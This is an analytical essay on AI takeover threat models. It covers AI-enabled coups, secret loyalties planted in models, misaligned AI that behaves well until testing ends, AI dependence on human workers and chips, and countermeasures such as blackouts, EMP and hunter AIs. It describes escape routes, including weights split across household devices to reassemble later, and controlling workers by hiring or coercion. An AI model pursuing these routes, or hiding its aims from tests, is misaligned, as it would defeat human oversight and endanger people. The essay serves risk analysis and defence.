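Kokotajlo thinks better technology accounts for only part of this. The Spanish had steel, horses and gunpowder, but they were still easy to kill, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this sort of thing before. They knew when they could break a promise and which local rulers would join them. They succeeded even while fighting one another. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him.

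Critics, including Matthew Barnett, replied that disease accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox swept through Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and Pizarro found the Incas in the middle of a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might need a period of chaos. He withdrew it after reading three long books on the subject, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. Afonso's case supports him, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. But Afonso wanted to hold ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire, so his case can't show that Cortés and Pizarro would have won without disease. Kokotajlo also denies that he picked three lucky winners, arguing that the conquistadors had few failures. This is too generous to them, since Spanish expeditions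 to Florida in 1528 and 1539 ended in disaster. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten on the Mexican coast, led the first.

The more serious objection is that Cortés depended on allies. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The campaign looks more like a war among the peoples of Mexico that left a small group of foreigners in power than like a tiny force overpowering a huge one. The Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled their former allies as well. Kokotajlo accepts that allies matter and includes them in his forecast. He imagines a war between two human factions, one of which has AI advisers. That faction wins, and by the end its advisers have become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down the people who don't.

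That story could happen even if nobody would knowingly side with machines against humanity. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés against the Aztecs, their old enemy, and had no reason to think of themselves as one side in a contest between continents. Eight billion people are a counterweight only if enough of them see the same threat and act against it together.

Acting together is difficult even when most people want the same thing. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson summarized an explanation from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so the plotters capture a radio station and announce that the army is already with them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, each soldier takes the silence as evidence that it is true. A tenth of an army can win this way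 even if the other nine-tenths prefer the old government, because the soldiers in that majority can't safely find out that they agree. An AI population that controlled the phone network could exploit the same uncertainty, and its members might be much better than human soldiers at knowing what the others would do.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

In all of these cases, the rulers still needed other people's cooperation. The British needed Indian soldiers, and Davidson noted that officers who had taken power in Ghana eventually handed it back after discontent spread through the society whose cooperation they needed. Automation could end rulers' dependence on people's cooperation.

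Noah Smith, an economics writer, made an early version of this argument in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014). Smith thought guns had given ordinary people their political power. In a related article, partly reprinted in *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), he describes a farmer around 1400 who, with two weeks' training, shoots a horse archer who has trained for war all his life. Armies of cheap infantry then dominated warfare for centuries, and guerrillas with rifles could defy the strongest states. Smith argued that once autonomous drones cost less than infantry, a rich few could own all the force they needed. In a passage quoted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that "robot enforced tyranny will be robust to shifts in popular opinion", unlike the tyrannies of Stalin and Mao.

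Smith mentions Stalin and Mao, who both ruled in the age of the gun and whose subjects did not overthrow them, so guns plainly didn't guarantee popular power. His stronger point is that even those dictators had armies made of people, whose opinions could change. Cost is also a doubtful test of when the danger begins, because a ruler who feared a mutiny might pay extra to replace human troops with robots that never refuse orders. Cheap drones still leave rulers dependent on people's cooperation while people fly them. Smith regards the war in Ukraine as a vindication, since drones now cause most of the daily casualties there, but he notes that they still mostly depend on skilled human pilots.

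Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the mechanism in more detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. They point out that even a dictator today relies on other people, whose loyalty he has to win and keep. AI systems could instead be built to obey one person. In their military example, a head of state insists that the new robots follow the commander in chief. A rival power is threatening, the army is in a hurry, and nobody settles what the robots should do when an order conflicts with the law. The robots then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

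The same substitution works outside the army. A head of state could replace officials who leak, delay or resign with AI systems that do none of these things, including at bodies meant to limit the executive, such as electoral commissions. If AI also did the work of strikers, a general strike would no longer stop the economy. AI could replace even the people who helped the ruler take power. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable to their citizens than governments funded by taxes, and Davidson and colleagues expect revenue from AI to have a similar effect.

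They also describe ways to take over an automated force without openly commanding it. An executive at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty to that executive and have each generation of AI build it into the next until the army's systems had it too. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could seize the robots directly. A company with automated factories could secretly build its own force. Timothy Lee hopes that officials and new recruits would report a secret weapons factory, but an automated factory might not have any recruits.

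A coup that relies on machines would not require automating the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units did not intervene. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that if a tenth of the machines were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, that tenth would be enough.

These are scenarios, not findings. Soldiers and civil servants could also see the replacement coming and resist it while they still had jobs. Davidson and colleagues themselves expect heavy scrutiny of military AI and pressure to make it follow the law. In April 2025 they thought it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, though they expected automated AI research to make it easier. The historical part of the argument is more solid. Established democracies rarely have military coups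 because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, but this expectation may not carry over to machines.

### When the AI has its own aims

A ruler who builds a robot army may lose control of it to an AI. Davidson said on AXRP that a president would be foolish to give an army to an AI known to be misaligned, but might put one that only seemed aligned in charge of the robots, stage a coup with them, and so end up "laying the groundwork for AI takeover". The coup would succeed at first because the AI had reasons to cooperate, but the AI would stop cooperating once it could do better alone.

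Once machines had replaced human soldiers, people would lose the defense that a human army provides. If a misaligned AI sent false orders to human soldiers, some would question the orders, and many would refuse to fire on their own towns. Machines under the AI's control would do neither. The president could not call on the old army because it would no longer exist, and citizens would already have lost their power to resist the president. An AI population would therefore not have to persuade millions of people to serve it or build their replacements from nothing, which is the hardest part of taking control, because human rulers would already have built the replacements.

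Machines can also refuse orders. Developers could train AI soldiers to reject illegal ones, and a loyal system might report a disloyal one. In a human army, refusal can start with a few soldiers and spread as others see it. But thousands of copies of one model given the same order would tend to make the same choice, so nearly all or nearly none would refuse. A training flaw that made one copy disloyal might make all of them disloyal. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together.

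Solving alignment, in the sense of getting AI to do what its controller wants, would keep the AI from taking the army for itself. But Davidson thinks the coup could go ahead either way, and that alignment would mainly determine whether a person or an AI ruled afterwards. Widely known doubts about alignment might even protect people for a time by making ambitious leaders afraid of their own robots.

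### Safeguards and their limits

Davidson and colleagues propose many safeguards against coups. Some would work much less well against a misaligned AI than against a human plotter.

| Safeguard | Against a human plotter | Against a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Train military AI to refuse illegal orders | The robots stay put when a leader orders a coup | Fails if the training only appeared to work |
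| Divide command among many officers, or require several approvals | No one person can move enough machines | Fails once the machines ignore orders |
| Buy from several independent AI developers | A hidden loyalty reaches only part of the force | Helps if the systems don't share the same flaw |
| Build in a remote off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment | People can stop the machines during a coup | Helps if the machines can't block the signal or seize the switch |
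| Bar AI weapons from firing on citizens, and leave human uprisings to human troops | The only force allowed to act is one that can refuse | Keeps a human army in being, though it may have to fight the machines |

Another difficulty in training AI to refuse illegal orders is deciding who interprets the law. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim to be acting legally. If the robots deferred to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If they relied on their own reading of the law, a clever plotter might find a loophole, and the robots would sometimes overrule their commanders. Davidson and colleagues have no general answer and recommend testing the systems on an enormous range of strange cases before deployment. Testing would make honest mistakes rarer, but it would help less against an AI that recognized the tests and behaved well until they were over.

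They also recommend audits for secret loyalties, in which outside experts examine a model, its training data and its training code. The same audits might reveal a misaligned AI's hidden aims. But if one developer were far ahead of the rest, only its own AI might be able to do the audit, and that AI might have the same secret loyalties or hidden aims. This is one reason they oppose a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other dangers. Several developers of similar ability could check each other's systems.

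A leader who wanted power could try to remove any of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract terms by itself, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy chance came along. This reply is less reassuring about a misaligned AI, which might look for a chance for years without losing interest. Safeguards that keep people in the chain of command help here because they don't depend on anyone having judged the AI correctly. If senior commanders could move large groups of robots only through junior human officers, and the robots couldn't act without those officers, each officer could still refuse. But the officers would also slow the force down, and a government that feared a faster enemy would be under pressure to remove them from the chain of command.

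## What AI systems need from human workers and supply chains

An AI population that no longer needed human soldiers would still run on chips that people make, power, cool and repair. If those people died or stopped working, the chips would eventually fail. This dependence protects humanity less if the machines could run for a long time without human labor, or if an AI would need only a few people to keep them running.

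### From the running model back to the mine

A model that is already running needs little from people. It runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic for AI, and software can move a job off a chip that breaks. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware faults caused 78 percent of the interruptions, and in many cases automation found the faulty servers and removed them from the job. Engineers still spent hours or days tracing chips that produced wrong numbers without reporting an error. They did this work at a keyboard, so a capable AI could take it over.

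Training new models is more fragile than running finished ones. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, and that restarting every chip after each failure leaves only 44 percent of the time for useful work. They raised this to 80 percent by restarting only the group of chips that contains the broken one. Failures mostly don't disrupt a finished model, because each copy runs on a small number of chips and the other copies keep running when one stops.

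Servers sometimes need physical repairs. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Some errors cleared only after a reset or a reboot, and one recovery took 23 hours. Engineers also replaced GPUs that kept failing. An AI could do most resets remotely, but replacing a GPU requires a person or a robot on site.

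Even so, a data center with no technicians might decline slowly. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off the Scottish coast and ran it for two years with nobody inside. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports that only eight servers failed, an eighth of the usual rate on land. Microsoft's researchers suspect that the container's nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people bumping into things helped. However, the servers were cooled by seawater and were not the hot-running GPU machines that AI uses today.

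Cooling on land takes more attention. Servers shut themselves down within minutes if the pumps or chillers stop. A well-maintained cooling system might run for months without anyone visiting, but filters clog, seals leak and cooling towers need treated water.

Without human workers, the electricity supply would probably suffer first. Automatic controls match generation to demand from second to second, but operators step in when a plant fails unexpectedly, and crews repair lines after storms. Gas-fired plants keep almost no fuel on site and depend on a working pipeline. Coal plants often have a month or two of coal on site, but staff have to keep the handling equipment running. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, but its safety systems would probably shut it down after the first serious disturbance that nobody corrected.

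No country has left a large grid unattended, so any estimate of how long one would run without workers is a guess. Most of it would probably fail within days or weeks, with some hydroelectric dams and solar farms lasting longer. A deliberate power cut would be faster, since people would choose when it happened. Backup diesel generators would keep a data center running for another day or two. A data center with its own solar panels and batteries might run for years, but a failed transformer could still shut it down. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, buyers often wait two years or more, and a crew has to install them.

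Without human workers, a chip factory would stop within days, because its machines need constant adjustment, fresh chemicals and new parts. The factory would also lose most of the chips in progress, since a silicon wafer spends around three months passing through many hundreds of steps. Existing data centers would keep running and lose capacity only as their chips wore out. The loss of mines would take longer still to have an effect. Much of the purest quartz in the chip supply chain, used for the crucibles that hold molten silicon, comes from around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. A hurricane shut the mines there in September 2024, and chip makers relied on their stocks until the mines reopened some weeks later.

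An AI population that suddenly lost its human workers would have to take over running some power plants almost immediately, but it would have years to learn the harder job of making chips.

### How long the chips would last

A simple model gives a rough idea of how many years. If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × (1 − f)^t

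*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) supplies a failure rate. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and in 54 days 148 interruptions came from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in their memory. Over a full year that gives

f ≈ (220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.09

or 9 percent, the figure that SpaceDaily also reports. Half the chips would be gone in a little over seven years.

Other records give very different rates. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes data from Titan, an American supercomputer, where 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs had a serious fault over nearly seven years. That is about 3.5 percent a year if all of them ran for the whole period. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month.

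| Source of the failure rate | Lost per year | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's undersea servers | 0.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Titan | 3.5% | 84% | 70% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| IBM, 2% a month | 21.5% | 30% | 9% | under 1% |
| IBM, 5% a month | 46% | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |

IBM counted many kinds of hardware failure, and technicians can repair a lot of them. But without technicians, a server with a broken power supply is as useless as one with a burnt-out GPU, so the faster rates may be more accurate for an abandoned data center. The Llama 3 rate may overstate permanent losses, since some of those GPUs probably worked again after a reset.

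Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the popular claim that AI chips last three years at most to a tweet quoting an anonymous Google architect, and finds better evidence against it. In the best-cooled part of the Titan supercomputer, more than 95 percent of the GPUs survived three years. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that the company had never retired a server containing A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020.

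Better software could also make up for lost chips. If a fraction f of the chips is lost each year and software raises the number of AI copies each chip can run by a fraction g, the population shrinks only when (1 − f)(1 + g) is less than 1. With f at 9 percent, a gain of 10 percent a year is enough to keep the population from shrinking. Such gains must run out eventually, but an AI population with electricity and cooling could probably last for years on the chips it already had.

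### What self-sufficiency would take

Without new chips, an AI population would eventually die out. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died (*Self-sufficient AI*, 2026). The definition covers the AIs together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they rely on.

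An AI with the right skills could fail this test if people had never put it to use. If humans still ran the power plants when they died, the AIs might not be able to build robots in time to keep the plants running. Besides upkeep, self-sufficiency as Cotra describes it would require the AIs to mine raw materials, make wafers, etch chips and put up buildings. They would also need new sources of power and materials as the old ones ran out, and protection from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

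Cotra wrote in January 2026 that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She expects companies to automate chip production almost as soon as they can, with regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks delaying them by no more than a couple of years. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, she notes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy today would reduce its output to zero. She defines adequacy as the point when machines could just barely produce something on their own, parity as the point when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people, and supremacy as the point when output would rise without people. By this measure, the production of AI, from mines to finished data centers, has not reached adequacy.

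### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10 percent. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Cotra says companies already build humanoid robots by the thousand. She suspects these robots are of little use mainly because their software is poor, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Robots can dance, because dancing is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and a human hand is full of touch sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that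 engineers lack even the sensors to collect training data about touch. She also mentioned a common reply, that robots might manage with different sensors, just as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to supplement cameras that are worse than eyes.

Lee later qualifies this argument, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. That makes repairs a more serious obstacle than hands. A human body can work for decades, whereas he describes a robot prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and breaks down after a few days. Blake (2026) gives somewhat better figures in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026*, with two to four hours of running time and manufacturing costs of $30,000 to $150,000 per robot, but also reports that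 robot hands still regularly fail to grasp things.

Robots can keep themselves going only if they do more work than their repairs require. Suppose a robot works u hours between breakdowns, and each repair, including making the parts, takes r hours of robot labor. Repairs then use a fraction r/u of all robot labor, and if r is larger than u, robots break down faster than they can repair one another. A robot that works for 100 hours and takes 20 to repair easily meets this condition, but a factory owner might still choose a human worker instead. Lee's point about repair costs therefore mostly concerns profit. It still matters, because companies are unlikely to build millions of unprofitable robots, and a rogue AI would start with whatever robots companies had built.

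Lee's other main worry is tacit knowledge, the workers' know-how that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong otherwise. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chips are so profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

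Cotra's better answer to Lee's thought experiment, in which the engineers' knowledge vanishes overnight, is that an AI that had worked beside them for years would have recorded much of it. Trial and error is less promising in a chip factory, because fully testing a new process can take as long as a wafer takes to pass through the factory, and more intelligence wouldn't shorten that wait very much. Collier added that the thousands of suppliers further up the chain have less reason to train an AI on their methods. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

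Lee expects companies to stop short of that. In most factories, a simple machine bolted to the floor does 90 percent of a task more cheaply than a humanoid could, and a person brings it the parts. Companies can push automation to 95 or 99 percent, hire people for the rest and expand the whole system. The remaining jobs are also spread across the world and need someone on site, whether at a mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in a crawl space running cable.

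His long forecast is based largely on the robots he has covered as a journalist. Six years before the debate, he watched delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. They still aren't, although he can't name a breakthrough they lacked. The self-driving company Waymo took far longer than people expected to get from handling 99 percent of situations to a working service, and it will need years more to expand. He thinks that once a robot matches a human body, it would take another 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million or more of them.

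This is good evidence about how quickly human engineers and businesses put robots to work, but weaker evidence about a world where AI outperforms every human expert at computer-based work, which Cotra expects in the early 2030s. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that such AIs could use human labor to build robot bodies, and could handle the whole process of making more of themselves within perhaps a year or two. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He and Cotra therefore disagree less about when AI will have those abilities than about how quickly it could then produce enough robots. Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI could do without ordinary robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this might take decades, and notes that engineers who can build airliners still can't build a bird.

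Both named the number of humanoid robots as something to watch. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Shipments in the first half of the year were nearly four times those of a year earlier. But Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that more than 60 percent of these went into entertainment, research, education and data collection. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. AgiBot, the largest maker, told Global Times that long-term maintenance is a separate challenge from building a prototype (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Lee's view is similar.

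Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. That rise has started, and it should shift his forecast somewhat toward Cotra's. But a robot that entertains visitors at a theme park is poor evidence that robots will soon be able to repair a pump.

### How many people would be enough

Full self-sufficiency matters most for whether AI could survive human extinction, while whether AI could take control depends more on how many people it would still need. Cotra guessed that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of workers, and Lee agreed, but nobody has mapped the supply chain well enough to check that number.

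Earlier in the conversation, Cotra asked Lee to imagine people with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. They would need no expertise, because the AI would supply it. Lee thinks this could work a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. He and Cotra disagree about how many people would be needed. Cotra suggested that a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee first said tens of millions, and later that he didn't know whether the figure was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

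Their disagreement is partly about automation and partly about geography. If the supply chain needs B workers, human or robot, and robots do a share a of the work, then B × (1 − a) workers must be human. With B at 20 million, automating 99 percent of the work leaves 200,000 people, and automating 99.99 percent leaves 2,000. But if each of S sites needs at least m people, the total can't fall below S × m, however good the average robot is. With 10,000 sites and five people at each, that minimum is 50,000. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why Lee's example of a mine in Chile is such a good objection, since Cotra's figure of thousands would require most sites to run with nobody there.

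An AI population could run fewer sites, since it has no use for most of what the modern economy makes, and it could fly repair crews between them. But its human workers would need food, housing and medicine, which other people would have to provide. The first version of such an economy seems more likely to need tens of thousands of people than a few thousand, and today's economy needs far more. At the rate Counterpoint counted in 2026, about 50,000 humanoid robots a year, replacing 20 million workers one for one would take about 400 years, though shipments are growing fast.

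The earpieces would also change how much power each worker had. Today, a chip engineer who refuses to work withholds knowledge that few others have. A worker who only follows instructions from an earpiece is easy to replace with anyone else who can do the physical work. Workers could therefore lose most of their bargaining power even while an AI still needed millions of them.

### Why needing workers would not stop an AI from ruling

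An AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to kill everyone before it was self-sufficient, because the power would fail and it would stop running. This reason doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, and it doesn't rule out a takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical work. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* likewise argues that an AI without robots could rule by enslaving people, but that it would need its own robots to survive once people were gone.

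An AI might be able to hire the workers it needs rather than enslave them. People already run power plants and chip factories for wages, and many would keep doing so for an AI, especially if they didn't know who was paying.

If an AI did use force, the number of guards it needed would depend on the number of workers. The usual rule of thumb is 20 guards per 1,000 people, so 50,000 workers would take only 1,000 guards, or 10,000 at ten times that density. With 20 million workers and 40 million family members, it would take 1.2 million. Cotra has a similar concern that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a few willing defectors or frightened captives could be enough.

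An AI's need for workers also protects mainly the people who do the work. Twenty million workers are one in 400 of the world's population, and 50,000 are one in 160,000. Killing most other people would probably wreck the economy that feeds and supplies the workers, so an AI would have reason to spare many more people than it employed, though that reason weakens as the supply chain gets simpler.

Self-sufficiency wouldn't remove the restraint all at once. An AI population that had only just reached adequacy would lose most of its output if it killed everyone, so it would still gain by keeping people at work. That gain would disappear by the time the population reached supremacy.

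An AI that depended on human workers would have a strong reason to make them build robots. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* describes an AI that takes power in a single country through human puppets and then spends about a year building robots, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The AI would be most vulnerable to attack from other countries during that year, if their governments recognized what the factories were for.

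## Who suffers more when electricity and networks are cut

An AI that needs a year to build robots needs electricity throughout that year, and people still run the power stations, so cutting the power is an obvious way to stop it. But people depend on the same grid for water, medicine, food and computing, so a power cut could hurt them before it hurts the AI.

### The first hours and the following weeks

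Data centers keep running when the grid fails. On July 22, 2026, a transmission line in northern Virginia broke down, and about 3,800 megawatts (MW) of demand switched to backup power. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes this as the largest such transfer that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, has experienced. An engineer who designs these backup systems explains in Power Magazine that batteries take over within a fraction of an alternating-current cycle, the generators start, and the computers keep running without losing a transaction.

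According to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*, the generators can then run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored on site, though many sites hold less. Data centers had 55 gigawatts (GW) of diesel generators in 2024. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, also an average of 55 GW. In a long outage, data centers would probably run short of fuel before they ran short of generators, unless tanker trucks kept refilling the tanks.

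People have less protection from power cuts than AI systems do. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours on April 28, 2025. Officials counted eight deaths, half of them from causes such as generator fumes and candle fires. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate 167 excess deaths in Spain over the three days starting with the blackout (95 percent credible interval 28 to 300), more than half of them among women aged 85 or over. They found no clear rise in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week, where some of the very frail people who died might have died within days anyway. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain, a rise of 4.2 percent, but their interval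 included zero.

The weather in Spain was mild that day. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that found that deaths rose by about 11 percent in the three days after a typhoon blacked out Tokyo in 2019. During the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, accidental deaths more than doubled and other deaths rose by about 25 percent.

Longer outages do other kinds of damage. Most of Venezuela lost power for several days in March 2019. The pumps that supply Caracas with water stopped, and people filled bottles from springs and drainage pipes. Shops couldn't take cards, hyperinflation had made cash nearly useless, and looters emptied hundreds of stores in Maracaibo. In September 2017 Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid, which took most of a year to repair. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that by the following February, 2,975 more people had died than expected,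 in a population of 3.3 million. The blackout did not cause all of those deaths, because the storm did other harm too. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from the mainland, which nobody could send in a worldwide blackout.

| Time since the power cut | A data center with diesel backup | People |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Batteries take over | Trains, elevators and traffic lights stop |
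| Minutes | Generators start and computing continues | Hospitals start their own generators; most shops can't take cards |
| Hours | No change | Phone networks fade as batteries run down; people on home ventilators are in danger |
| Two to four days | Fuel runs out and computing stops | Food spoils, taps run dry in many places, hospitals need more fuel |
| Weeks | Off, with the model still on its disks | Food distribution and sanitation break down, and deaths mount |
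| Months | Restarts if power returns | Survivors rebuild |

For up to four days, a general blackout would hurt people but barely affect the AI. After that the AI would stop, while most people would still be alive and able to act. A short blackout is therefore the worst choice for humans, because it would harm them without stopping the AI.

Some data centers will last longer without the grid because they will generate their own power from gas. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of gas-fired generation could be running at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. It expects data centers to use about 950 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 108 GW, so on-site gas could supply at most about a quarter of their electricity. Those sites would keep computing through a blackout until someone shut off the gas pipeline or a machine broke and nobody repaired it.

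### A stored model can wait

A dialysis patient who dies on the third day of a power cut cannot be brought back, but an AI model can be restarted when power returns to its data center. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in a file, and hard drives and tapes can keep data for years without electricity. Once a person or a program loads the file, the AI resumes, losing only what its running copies had not saved.

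Ending a blackout could be as dangerous as starting one. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which stops a rogue AI from acting, from threat neutralization, which gets rid of it. If people restore the power before neutralizing the AI, they face roughly the same threat as before and have already suffered the harm of the blackout. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that has split its weights among thousands of household devices in advance, leaving a small program to monitor the news and reassemble the model when the authorities begin to relax. The model might run very slowly on such hardware, but it would have information about how its first attempt failed. An AI would need access to a great many devices to do this.

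People could guard against such a return by restoring electricity while keeping the networks off, or by replacing the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher considers replacement the safest option but doubts that anyone would choose it unless the AI had already done almost unlimited damage. People would be strongly tempted to plug the old machines back in, especially if the AI showed no signs of activity.

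Waiting is risky for the AI too. While it is off, it can't respond as people search for copies, delete them and install better switches. It also needs someone to restore the power. If a blackout lasted so long that industrial society collapsed, the AI's file might sit on its disk until the disk decayed.

### Last resorts against an AI spread around the world

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examines the case in which people have acted too late. He assumes an AI that has spread around the globe or soon will, can function without human maintainers, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He assesses three things the United States could do about it alone and at short notice.

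The most violent option is to explode a nuclear weapon far above the ground, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power equipment over a wide area. Vermeer doubts that the pulse would reliably destroy the computers, because buildings weaken it, and large data centers may weaken it considerably. Nobody can find out how much damage it would do without setting one off. He estimates that covering even a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. These would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate with their own nuclear weapons.

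Vermeer also argues that a blackout of any kind must harm the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it harms humanity's efforts to survive. A pulse could easily fail this test, because it would wreck the power and communications that people needed to keep fighting, while an AI with shielded robots or backed-up systems might recover sooner. He concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that authorities who know which machines to target would do better to cut the power to a cluster of data centers or to a region.

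Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer considers it very hard to do. Its designers built it to survive the loss of its parts, and thousands of organizations in many countries run it. The most practical target may be the domain name system, the directory that translates names into numerical addresses, because American organizations run nine of the twelve groups of servers at its root. But Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem", since people are the ones who need names, and expects that a capable AI could use the numbers instead. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points, some 600 undersea cables and private links, and would probably slow traffic without stopping it. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services and industrial plants would lose connections they rely on, and people would have to organize the hunt for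 the AI without the internet.

The remaining option is specialized defensive AI. One kind would copy itself widely and use up computing power to leave less for the rogue AI. Another kind, a hunter, would track down the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options and would do less damage to infrastructure, but he calls them highly speculative. A hunter under tight human control might be too limited to win, and one with enough freedom to win might become a second rogue AI. The hunter's owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to find computers wherever it could, but the hunter would lose that advantage if the owners also cut the power. Vermeer suggests using the hunter before shutting down the internet, which seems the right order.

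He does not expect any of the three to be reliable, alone or combined, and concludes that governments should focus on preventing the situation and planning together beforehand. He left out cutting off particular data centers because he was looking for measures with global reach, so his paper is not evidence against it. The paper suggests that the method works much better before the AI has spread.

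### Who would believe a threat to cut the power

A government might prefer to threaten a power cut without ever carrying it out. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post about a conflict with AI agents that have escaped their developer, treats kill switches as this kind of bargaining leverage. But the AI has no reason to give way if it can see that people would lose more by cutting the power than by yielding.

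Suppose that H is the harm a power cut would do to people, L is the harm they would suffer by yielding, and p is the chance that the cut stops the AI for good. If a failed cut leaves people no better off than yielding would have, then cutting the power costs them H + (1 − p)L, and yielding costs them L. Cutting is better when

H < pL

which means that L must be greater than H/p. Below that level the threat is a bluff, and an AI that can do the arithmetic knows it.

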